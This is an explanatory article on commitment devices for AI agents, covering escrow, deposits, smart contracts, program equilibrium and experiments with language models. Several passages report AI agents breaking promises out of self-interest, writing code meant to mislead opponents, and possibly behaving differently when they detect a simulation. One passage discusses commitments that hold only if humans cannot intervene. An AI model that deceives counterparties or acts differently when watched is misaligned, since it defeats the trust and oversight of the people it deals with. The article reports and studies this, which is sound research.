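# Escrow, smart contracts and permission systems as commitment devices for AI agents

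## Why agreements between AI agents may need outside enforcement

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out actions such as booking a flight or paying a supplier without step-by-step instruction. Agents have begun to deal with one another. In *Project Deal*, a one-week classified-ads market that the AI company Anthropic ran for staff in its San Francisco office, its model Claude bought, sold and haggled on the employees' behalf. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards.

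In an agreement between AI agents, one may pay now and the other deliver later, or each may hold back from something as long as the other does. Language models write promises fluently, but writing a promise does not bind a model to keep it. A commitment device is an arrangement outside an agent's control that makes breaking an agreement impossible or leaves the agent worse off for breaking it. In escrow, for example, a third party or a program holds the money until a stated condition is met. Other examples are enforceable contracts and spending caps that the agent cannot lift.

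### A promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two agents have agreed to send each other a file. Sending costs the sender 1, receiving is worth 2, and each agent starts with 1. Neither sees what the other does until both have acted, and they will not meet again. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard model of an agreement that both sides want and neither has a reason to keep. Sending the file counts as cooperating and withholding it as defecting. The payoffs, with A's first in each cell, are:

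| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of mechanisms that might get language models to cooperate, uses a game between two players, A and B. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets 1 more by defecting whatever B does, so in game theory terms defection strictly dominates cooperation. B faces the same choice. Two players who each maximise their own score therefore end with 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

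Suppose A announces beforehand that it will cooperate. The payoffs in the table stay the same. If B believes A and cooperates, A gets 3 by breaking its promise and 2 by keeping it. If B doesn't believe A and defects, A gets 1 by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking its promise in both cases, and B can work this out, so B has no reason to take the announcement into account. This is true even if A meant what it said, because A faces the same payoffs when it has to act.

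Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and do not restrict what the sender does next. Cheap talk can still carry information when the parties' interests are close enough, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of the theory. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by hunting a stag together. A player who says "stag" and is believed therefore has good reason to hunt it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who promises to cooperate does better by defecting, whatever the other player does.

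Experiments with language models fit this division fairly well. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) reports that agents cooperated almost perfectly in coordination games when they could exchange messages, but that group cooperation disappeared entirely once a single agent signaled cooperation and always defected. Some of the remaining agents kept trying to cooperate even after they detected the betrayal, which raised the defector's earnings.

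The argument from the payoff table applies to a player that maximises its own score, which a language model may not do. It may keep its word out of habits learned in training, and messages may steady its behaviour for reasons that game theory leaves out. However, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models mostly defect when given only the bare game. The stronger reason to assume that an agent maximises its own score is that the other party cannot rely on the agent's owner having prompted or trained it to be kind, and usually cannot check.

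### Removing the option or pricing it

Dafoe and colleagues describe two kinds of commitment device. A "hard" device removes options, as when an invading general burns his own boats. A "soft" device leaves every option open but changes what each is worth, typically through a penalty.

In the payoff table, a hard device that binds only one player can leave that player worse off. Suppose some mechanism makes it impossible for A to defect, and B knows this. B can then get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so it defects and leaves A with 0, which is worse for A than having no device. For this reason, Tewolde and colleagues leave this kind of one-sided commitment off their list of mechanisms that can resolve the dilemma. The device can instead bind both players, so that only the cell with 2 each remains. Or A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B then gets 2 by cooperating and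 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Conditional commitments are harder to construct because the device has to detect or predict what B does. Dafoe and colleagues observe that most conditional commitments in ordinary life require the consent of several parties, as a legal contract does.

Defecting gives A 1 more than cooperating, whatever B does, and a soft device works by offsetting that advantage. If A is certain to be fined 1.5 for defecting, its payoff from defection falls from 3 to 1.5 when B cooperates and from 1 to −0.5 when B defects. Cooperation gives A 2 and 0 in those cases, so it is now the better choice in both.

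Much of this thinking comes from the social sciences, where scholars have long used an inability to make credible promises or threats to explain war, failed trade and civil conflict. Computer scientists studying multi-agent systems were writing about commitment protocols by the late 1990s. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (Dafoe et al., 2020) brought these lines of work together for AI. It listed commitment alongside understanding, communication and institutions as a capability that cooperation needs, and named smart contracts, cryptography and trusted hardware as ways for people to delegate commitments to machines.

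Later papers examine how to build commitment devices for AI agents. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) object that research on cooperative AI often takes credible commitment for granted, for instance by assuming that agents can prove which code they run. They point to blockchains as a place where such devices already face opponents with real money at stake. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) group commitment devices with other systems that sit outside the agent, which they compare to traffic lights, in contrast to driver training. They doubt that human commitment devices will work unchanged for AI agents, because lawsuits and public shame work on people, but it is unclear how reliably an agent built on a language model responds to the threat of either. They expect software-based devices to be more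 fruitful in the short term.

### How large a deposit has to be

Few penalties are certain. Often a party puts up a deposit and forfeits it if someone finds that it broke its promise. This forfeiture is called slashing. A short calculation shows how large the deposit must be.

Let *g* be the gain from defecting, *q* the chance of being caught, and *d* the deposit. A player who keeps its promise gets some payoff *v*. A player who breaks it gets *v* + *g* and loses *d* with probability *q*, so on average it gets *v* + *g* − *q* × *d*. Keeping the promise pays when

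*q* × *d* > *g*, or equally *d* > *g* / *q*.

In the payoff table, the gain from defecting, *g*, is 1 whichever way the other player moves. If half of defections are detected, *q* is 0.5 and the deposit must exceed 2, since at exactly 2 the player is indifferent. With a deposit of 3, the average loss from defecting is 1.5, which deters as well as the certain fine above. The required deposit grows quickly as detection gets worse, from about 1.1 when *q* is 0.9 to 10 when *q* is 0.1.

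The condition assumes that an honest player never loses its deposit, which may not hold in real schemes. If the judge wrongly punishes honest players with probability *p*, an honest player loses *p* × *d* on average, and the condition becomes (*q* − *p*) × *d* > *g*. With *q* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.1, the deposit must exceed 2.5 times *g*. If the judge punishes honest players as often as dishonest ones, *q* − *p* is zero and no deposit is large enough.

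The condition also requires the gain to be known in advance. Sun and colleagues consider monitoring and penalties inadequate where payoffs are "fat-tailed", meaning that very large gains occasionally occur, and they cite losses of $20 million to people who exploited such an asymmetry. A deposit sized to deter cheating for a gain of 1 will not deter it when the gain is 1,000. A deposit sized for the rare large gain would have to stay locked up all year, and the party may not have that much money.

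Sun and colleagues discuss the alternative of building integrity into the device, using cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as agreed, so that nobody has to detect cheating afterwards. In 2023, they estimated that this increased running time ten- to twentyfold on an ordinary processor for networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by present standards. That explains why deployed systems at the time mostly relied on monitoring and penalties.

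### The agent acts and the principal pays

So far, "player" has meant someone who both makes a choice and bears its result. With AI agents, these two roles usually belong to different parties. The agent chooses, while its principal, the person or company it acts for, usually owns the money and bears the losses. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who hands an agent their banking credentials and does not want it to give the money to charity, however good its intentions. Because an agent has to put its principal's interests first, two well-behaved agents can still be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other.

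AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a fine falls on the principal, the person or company an agent acts for. A court has nobody to pursue until someone connects the agent to its principal. Chan and colleagues call this connection identity binding and compare it to the number plate on a car. Without it, a principal can abandon an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name. This weakens a deposit less than a lawsuit, because the money is already locked up and nobody has to find the principal to take it.

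In the deposit condition, the agent makes the decision, but the deposit *d* is the principal's money. If the agent's objective closely tracks the principal's money, the condition applies as it stands. If the agent aims only to finish a task, the *d* that affects its choice may be close to zero, even though the principal loses the full amount. The deposit can still work indirectly, because a principal who keeps losing deposits has reason to change the agent's instructions, replace the model or stop using it. Experiments are needed to show how much a fine directly changes what a model does.

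An agent's principal can also undo its commitments. Chan and colleagues note that if a device works by altering the model so that it will take a promised action, the user can simply shut the agent down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the more general point that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to machines. This conflicts with the wish to be able to stop an agent that misbehaves. A locked deposit eases the conflict somewhat, because the principal can still shut the agent down but loses the deposit if doing so breaks the agreement.

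### Two copies of one model

Two copies of the same model may still need outside enforcement, even though they share every weight (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Each might reason that the other will make the same decision it does. If that were certain, the only possible outcomes would be 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so cooperation would be better. Philosophers and game theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

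Two copies of the same model are not certain to make the same choice. Each is an instance, meaning a running copy with its own user, conversation history, memory and tools, and Chan and colleagues stress that instances of one model can behave differently. For example, one copy's user may have told it to get the best price, while the other's user wants the sofa gone by Friday. Once the two choices can differ, the payoff table applies again, and each copy does better by defecting.

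Copies may also serve different principals, as the Claude agents in Project Deal did. Those agents had the same maker but did not share money, and a gain for the seller could be a loss to the buyer. Even within a single experiment, the designer may score copies separately. In self-play tests by Wyse and colleagues, a model faces an identical copy of itself and each tries to maximise its own points.

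Promises about the future are also hard to rely on because one of the copies may no longer be running when the promise comes due. Wyse and colleagues compare the problem to paying a contractor for a house that will take more than a year to build, where the buyer pays first and hopes to benefit later. An agent's operator (whoever runs the agent or the platform it works on) can end it at any time, including between payment and delivery. Starting a new copy does not restore the promise, because the copy has the same weights but no record of what its predecessor agreed to unless someone passes it on. Such an agent also has little reputation to lose, so it has less reason to finish the job than a builder in a small town.

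When one owner funds both copies, a fine that one pays the other costs the owner nothing. If A must pay B 5 for defecting, A's balance falls by 5, B's rises by 5, and the owner's total stays the same. For the owner, the deposit in the condition above is therefore zero, whatever its nominal size. The fine costs the owner something only if the money leaves the owner's accounts, by going to an outsider or by being destroyed.

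Such an owner hardly needs the fine if each copy acts to maximise the total payoff, which is 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one defects and 2 when both do. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) work out how much sharing this takes in general. Each player keeps a share *s* of its own payoff and passes the rest to the other. Here, a player who defects gains 1, of which it keeps *s*, but reduces the other player's payoff by 2, of which it would have received a share 1 − *s*. Cooperation is therefore better when 2 × (1 − *s*) > *s*, or when *s* is below two thirds. Crediting each copy with half of the joint total sets *s* to one half, which removes the dilemma. Separate principals could reach the same result by agreeing to share payoffs, but that agreement would itself need enforcing.

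A fine between two copies of an agent with the same owner might still alter their choices if each is instructed to maximise its own balance. But the fine is then an internal accounting rule that the owner can cancel at will, and it gives outsiders no assurance. It can also mislead a stranger who sees an agent's large deposit but doesn't know that, if forfeited, the money goes to another agent with the same owner.

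### Smart contracts

Several commitment devices for software agents depend on smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that holds funds and releases them by fixed rules. It is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common so that no single one can rewrite it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, agent A commits to pay agent B under certain conditions by writing the rule as a program and placing it on the blockchain, where B can read it before relying on it. If the rule contains no way out, neither A nor A's principal can take the money back. Two people could use the same program in the same way. The main limitation is that the program can't observe events outside the blockchain. It can register that a payment arrived on the blockchain, but it needs an outside report to determine whether a building's paintwork matches the agreement. Another weakness is that whoever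 assembles the next batch of transactions can see what others are about to do and insert their own transaction just before or after. Sun and colleagues treat this practice as a warning for any system in which a go-between sees everyone's commitments.

### Four questions to ask of any commitment device

Escrow commits a payment, and a deposit makes a party lose money if it breaches the agreement, but neither compels anyone to do good work.

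Whether an agreement is worth having often depends on what the commitment device leaves uncovered. A rule may require that a file be delivered but not that it be useful, and a party that wants to cheat will look for gaps like this.

The parties must also trust whoever or whatever decides whether the promise was kept, since that judgement determines *q*. Sun and colleagues describe a go-between who certifies facts about the agents and takes bribes to misreport them, at no risk, because no single agent holds evidence of the cheating. A device that removes the need to trust a counterparty may therefore still require the parties to trust a judge, a programmer or a platform.

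Finally, outside enforcement has visible costs, such as fees and computing time, but locking up money often costs more. The parties also cannot change their minds. Chan and colleagues mention an agent that misunderstands its user and commits funds to a project the user does not support. The user could back out of an unenforced promise with an apology, but would lose the money under a binding commitment.

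## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

A player who commits to cooperate only if the other player cooperates needs a way to find out what the other will do. When both players are computer programs, each can read the other's code before either acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites versions of this idea going back to 1984, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gave it the form that later work uses.

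In a program game, each player hands in a program instead of choosing a move. A shared computer gives every program the text of the others and runs them all. Each program then outputs a move in the underlying game, such as sending the file or withholding it. Tennenholtz builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and text that other programs can read. He calls a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player would gain by handing in a different program while the others keep theirs.

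Programs that can read each other's code do not necessarily cooperate. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither gains by switching, because the other program will defect whatever it reads. Cooperation requires programs whose moves depend on the code they read.

### Matching an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the text of the other program. If the two are identical it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

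Suppose both players submit this program in the file exchange, with the same payoffs as before. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If B submits anything else, the texts differ and A's program defects, which leaves B with at most 1. The same holds for A, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players meet only once and need no judge, and the comparison always finishes because neither program has to predict what the other would do.

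The weakness is that any difference in the text, even a renamed variable, prevents cooperation. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version of the program. The two versions would treat any opponent in much the same way, yet they defect against each other.

### Proving that the other program cooperates

Another design is a program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The best-known version is FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced in 2014 and Lin, Zhu and colleagues describe in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

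Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains how two FairBots can cooperate even though their rules seem circular. A cooperates only if it can prove that B will, and B only if it can prove that A will. The theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Let *S* be the statement "A and B both cooperate". By the theorem, if the system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.

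1. Suppose that *S* has a proof. Then there is also a proof that B cooperates and a proof that A cooperates, because *S* includes both claims.
2. A searches for a proof that B cooperates, finds it, and cooperates. B does the same with the proof about A. So *S* is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them too. It can therefore prove that if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true.
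4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *S*.
5. Since *S* has a proof, A and B find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

Step 3 shows only what would follow if *S* had a proof, without assuming that one exists. By Löb's theorem, this is enough to prove *S*.

The argument works even if the two programs' code differs, so FairBots written by different programmers can still cooperate. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never finds a proof that a defector will cooperate, so an opponent gets 2 if it provably cooperates and at most 1 if it does not. The argument also assumes that the proof search can run for as long as it needs. A practical FairBot has to stop searching at some point and defect if it has found no proof, so it cooperates with another FairBot only if its time limit is long enough to find the proof.

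### Simulating the other program

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that uses simulation instead of proof. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. He compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

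The simulated program may itself simulate its opponent, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without running a simulation, which ends the chain. Every earlier program then copies the move of the program it simulated, so two simulating programs always cooperate with each other. With ε at 0.1, each player's program sets off nine simulations on average.

To see what the program does to an opponent's incentives, let *p* be the probability that the opponent cooperates with it. The program cooperates outright with probability ε, and with probability 1 − ε it copies a simulated move, which is cooperation with probability *p*. It therefore cooperates with probability

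*q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*.

In the file exchange, the opponent gets 1 to begin with, 2 more if the program cooperates, and 1 less if it cooperates itself. Its average payoff is 1 + 2*q* − *p*, which becomes

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*.

If ε is below 1/2, the opponent's expected payoff rises with *p*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. With ε at 0.1, an opponent that always defects gets 1.2. The threshold is 1/2 because cooperating directly lowers the opponent's payoff by 1 but also raises the program's chance of cooperating by 1 − ε, which adds 2(1 − ε).

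A lower ε makes the program harder to exploit but increases the computation needed to run it. At ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets only 1.02, but two simulating programs need 99 simulations each on average.

The table compares the three designs in the file exchange, with the design's own payoff first and the opponent's second.

| Opponent | Exact-copy program | FairBot | Simulating program, ε = 0.1 |
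|---|---|---|---|
| Identical program | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Same design, different wording | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Always cooperates | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Always defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 1.2 |

The simulating program has trouble with more than two players. If it has to simulate two opponents, each of those may simulate two more, and when ε is small, simulations start faster than they end. Simulating one opponent at random takes less computation but can leave the program without enough information to decide whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues show this with a three-player game in which players 2 and 3 can either contribute to everyone or keep more for themselves, and player 1 can move points from one of them to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and the result is defection, player 2 may be cheating or may be punishing player 3 for cheating.

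One way to keep programs from simulating each other forever is to give them all the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a threshold ε and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every program with the beginning of the list removed, which places each simulation in an earlier round. The simulations have to end because the list gets shorter each time, and the program can respond to the whole imaginary history. This requires a source of random numbers that all the players trust.

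### Which agreements programs can sustain

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, similar to the one for repeated games, which shows that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by each choosing moves independently, with or without randomising. They are individually rational if each player gets at least the amount to which the others could hold it down.

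The proof uses a longer version of the exact-copy program. Its text lists every player's agreed move and, for each player, the punishment the others will impose if that player submits a different text. Everyone submits the same text, and each program uses its player's number to find its part. A player who submits something else is punished and ends up no better off than under the agreement.

In the file exchange, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so the theorem allows any feasible outcome that gives both players at least 1. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. If A always cooperates and B cooperates half of the time, A gets 1 on average and B gets 2.5. A has no reason to withdraw, because mutual defection would also give it 1. The theorem gives no basis for choosing the even split over this outcome, so the players still have to agree on which program to hand in. A player who can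 publish first may try to impose the lopsided outcome, which is a problem for first-mover contracts in general.

In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved a broader result for two players, which covers any devices that respond to each other, such as contracts, published price promises or hired representatives. In one example, a couple negotiating a divorce can each hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. If the lawyers know each other's type, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate. The choice of lawyer is a commitment because the client can no longer negotiate in person.

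Their theorem is that a single set of devices is enough to reach every individually rational payoff that the two players could obtain by coordinating their moves, including payoffs that independent choices cannot produce. In one of their games, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. Taking turns would give them 5 each on average, but they play only once. If each randomises separately, the best equal payoff they can expect is 3.125. The devices can raise this to 5 with a lottery that neither player controls. For example, each player picks heads or tails at random, and the devices have A fight if the picks match and B fight if they differ. The odds stay even as long as one player picks at random.

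The commitments are voluntary, since either player can ignore the devices and play the original game. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether such devices could exist in practice.

Conditional promises can also fail to produce any outcome. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device rather than to its move, so that every pair of advertisements leads to definite prices. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, let players condition directly on each other's moves and give everyone the worst payoff in the game if the conditions do not settle on one outcome. With four or more players, any outcome can then be an equilibrium, because a lone deviation can always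 be made to cause a deadlock. This result depends on someone being able to impose the worst payoff.

### What changes when the player is a language model

Cooper and colleagues suggest that a program in these games could be a prompt that a person writes and a language model interprets. This raises the question of what counts as an agent's program, because the model's weights alone do not determine the agent's move.

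Exact-copy matching works badly for copies of a model that serve different principals. Their instructions differ, so comparing both weights and instructions finds no match. Comparing only the weights finds a match but does not reveal whether one copy's instructions tell it to cheat. The principals could agree on a shared paragraph of instructions and compare only that, but a private instruction elsewhere in the prompt could cancel it.

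Comparing full prompts would also expose information a principal wants to keep private, such as the highest price a buyer will pay. Most of the theory assumes the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends it to players with private information, using devices that reveal this information only under certain conditions.

FairBot needs a proof that the other program will cooperate, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Lin and colleagues add that no general method can decide how an arbitrary program will behave, and that very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. A FairBot that meets a language model would therefore usually find no proof and defect, even if the model was going to cooperate.

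The simulating program only has to run its opponent, so it does not matter that the weights are hard to interpret. However, it needs access to the other agent's weights and full instructions, or to a service that runs them faithfully. Each simulation is another run of a large model, and with ε at 0.1 there are nine on average. The simulated agent must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, because otherwise it may cooperate there and defect in the real transaction.

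A simpler approach is for the model to write a short program that plays on its behalf, because other models can read and run it. Most experiments so far have tested this approach or a version that uses ordinary prose instead of code.

### How well models read and write strategies

Before language models could write code, programs were poor at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every entry received its opponent's source code. The top three entries ignored that code and played at random. A 2014 tournament gave entrants a built-in way to simulate their opponents.

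Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models read such code better. They gave twelve models the code for 239 repeated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies from a public Python library. Each model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to get the right answers.

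The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It scored 88.0% after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84.2% after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models were therefore not just recognising famous strategies by name, although they may have seen similar code in training. Asking a model to reason step by step helped a lot, and raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. Strategies that involve randomness were harder to predict.

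To judge whether that is good enough, suppose that in the file exchange a reader cooperates whenever it judges the other program to be cooperative, and is right with probability *r* about either kind of program. A program that cooperates then gets 2*r* on average. A program that defects gets 3 when the reader is wrong and 1 when it is right, which averages 3 − 2*r*. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if *r* is above 3/4. Every model that the researchers prompted to reason step by step exceeded that accuracy on the original code, but several of the smaller ones fell short of it once the names were removed.

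These scores probably overstate how safely a player could rely on a model to read an opponent's code. The models only had to predict how a strategy treats a player who always cooperates, but a player needs to know how the opponent's program will treat its own program. The strategies in the library were also not written to fool a language model. An opponent that wants the payoff of 3 can search for code that the model misjudges, so safety depends on the model's accuracy on the most misleading program the opponent can find. Newer models will probably be better at both reading code and writing misleading code.

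In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both copies wrote a program, and the programs played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player. The copies could see the code their opponent had written in the previous stage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

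All three groups generally scored best against the copies with cooperative instructions, which the other two groups moderately exploited. According to classifications by a separate model, GPT-4o, the copies with deceptive instructions tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code mainly meant to mislead.

The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to past moves and do not need to read code. The cooperation in this experiment therefore looks more like ordinary cooperation between players who expect to meet again. It provides little evidence about single deals between strangers, the problem program equilibrium is supposed to solve.

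Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which groups that score above average grow. In the Coin Game, the copies that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both the cooperative copies and the deceptive ones could form a stable population, so being able to read code did not reliably eliminate deception.

Lin and colleagues worked on a similar idea at the same time. They had o4-mini read the other player's program and write the best reply to it, then revise its own program using error messages and game scores. In three small coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best possible result. In one of these games, they coordinated on the best move and scored 11 each, the maximum, although a wrong combination of moves can make each player lose 30. In a harder task, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, the results varied a lot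 and got worse in the later steps.

In the three coordination games, both players always received the same payoff, so neither could gain by cheating. The results show that a model can adapt its program to another player's, but they do not test commitment. Lin and colleagues justify the direct exchange of code by citing settings where nobody has a reason to deceive.

Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. In his game, a dictator receives 60 units and either keeps them all or splits them equally with a recipient. The dictator's strategy can depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself.

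Each extra unit of money in this game is worth less than the one before, so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 units are worth 4.11. Over both roles, two players who share get 6.87 each, and two who take get 4.11 each. A player who takes from one who shares gets 7.55 and leaves the other with 3.43. This is a mild Prisoner's Dilemma, because sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. By the same calculation as for the file exchange, cooperation would be worthwhile here even if the reader were right only about 60% of the time.

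Glass entered nine strategies. Mirror, which shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it, won with a score of 59.06. A strategy that always shares scored 48.08, and one that always takes came last with 40.43. For six of the nine, including both unconditional strategies, another entry did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

Two Mirrors create the same circularity as two FairBots, since each one's choice depends on the other's. Their instructions allow both to share or both to take, and no theorem settles which, because the instructions are in English. Claude chose to share, partly because it recognised the strategy as a relative of tit for tat. As Glass notes, this outcome came from the model's interpretation, not from the strategy. Two principals who count on this outcome are relying on how a particular model reads an ambiguous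 sentence.

Other models mostly interpreted the texts the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 matched it on 78. The disagreements all concerned strategies that judge how a recipient treats third parties. Such strategies also clashed with each other. For example, two strategies that would both share with ordinary cooperators take from each other, because one refuses to share with players who are too generous to defectors and the other refuses to share with anyone who would take from a generous player.

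The results come from nine short texts that Glass selected, and the rules ban secret signals between strategies. The results also depend on each extra unit of money being worth less than the last. If 60 units were worth exactly twice as much as 30, two players would gain nothing by both sharing instead of both taking. A company whose agents make many small trades may be closer to that case. The study is a single-author preprint, and its author discloses that Claude drafted substantial parts of the text.

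### Showing that the published code is the code that runs

All of these experiments assume that each agent runs the strategy it publishes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this assumption of perfect transparency among their limitations. An agent dealing with strangers could publish a FairBot but run a program that always defects. In a program game, the shared computer prevents this by running the same files it shows the players. Two companies dealing over the internet have no such computer, so they need another way to confirm which program is running.

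If a program is short, a smart contract can let other players verify that the code they read is the code that will run, because the computers that maintain a blockchain all run the code stored on it. Each player can publish its program there, and another contract can pass each program the other's code, collect their moves and pay out accordingly. The blockchain stores a compiled version of the program, so readers still have to compile the published source and confirm that the results match. They also have to make sure that the contract doesn't pass its work to a second contract that an administrator can replace, as some contracts do.

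After those checks, a player no longer has to trust the other side's operator, but it does have to trust that most of the network runs honestly, that the compiler works correctly, and that whoever read the code understood it. The main drawback is that many computers repeat every step. This is manageable for comparing two texts, but it takes a lot of computation for a long chain of simulations and is impractical for a large language model. A simulating program would also need random numbers from a source that neither player can predict or influence, because everything else on a public blockchain is visible and repeatable.

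Attested hardware can handle larger programs. Some processors can run a program in a sealed part of memory that the machine's owner cannot read or change. When the program loads, the processor computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the program changes. The processor then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The other player checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and checks that the fingerprint matches the code it has seen. With enough memory, the sealed program can include a language model's weights and instructions.

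This moves the trust to the manufacturer, which must have designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe. The operator usually has physical access to the machine, so the players must also trust that the operator cannot break the seal. The fingerprint must cover everything that affects the decision. If it covers the weights but not the instructions, it shows which model is running but not what the model has been instructed to do.

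A sealed program could also keep the agents' instructions private. Both agents would load their instructions into it, a published program inside would compare or simulate them, and only the two moves would come out. This resembles a mediator, a third party that acts for every player who delegates to it.

Neither a public contract nor attested hardware guarantees that a program's chosen move will be carried out. Tennenholtz points out that the computer that runs the programs does not have to be the one that carries out their moves. A smart contract can itself make a payment from funds it already holds. But if the move is to send a file, the operator can switch off the machine that should send it as soon as the other side's file has arrived.

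## Payment contracts and mediators compared in one experiment

In a payment contract, the two players agree on a payment between them that changes what each earns by cooperating or defecting. Either player can still defect by withholding its file.

### A payment contract in the file exchange

Suppose that before they choose, A and B both accept a rule that a player who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator an amount *t*. Nobody pays if both cooperate or both defect.

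If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating, because B now has to pay, and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is the better choice in both cases as long as *t* is more than 1. With *t* = 2, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting whatever B does, so A does not need to trust B or guess its move. The same is true for B, so both cooperate and neither pays anything. If one player defects, the contract changes how their total of 3 is divided, but not the total. A fine paid to an outsider would also deter defection, but a cooperator whose partner defected anyway would still get 0.

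The calculation assumes that someone can see who defected and that the payment always arrives. If it arrives only with probability *q*, *t* has to exceed 1/*q*, by the same reasoning as for deposits. The defector must also have the money, which is a reason to lock it up in advance.

### Why both players have to accept

It would be simpler if each player could promise payments without the other's signature. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie 2002, published in a journal in 2005) examines this arrangement. Players first announce binding promises to pay each other amounts that depend on how the game turns out, and then they play the game. The outcome is often inefficient, even though the promises cost nothing to make and everyone knows the payoffs.

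In the main example, two players each decide whether to contribute to something they both use. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, then contributing is never worse than not contributing, and both contributing is a stable outcome.

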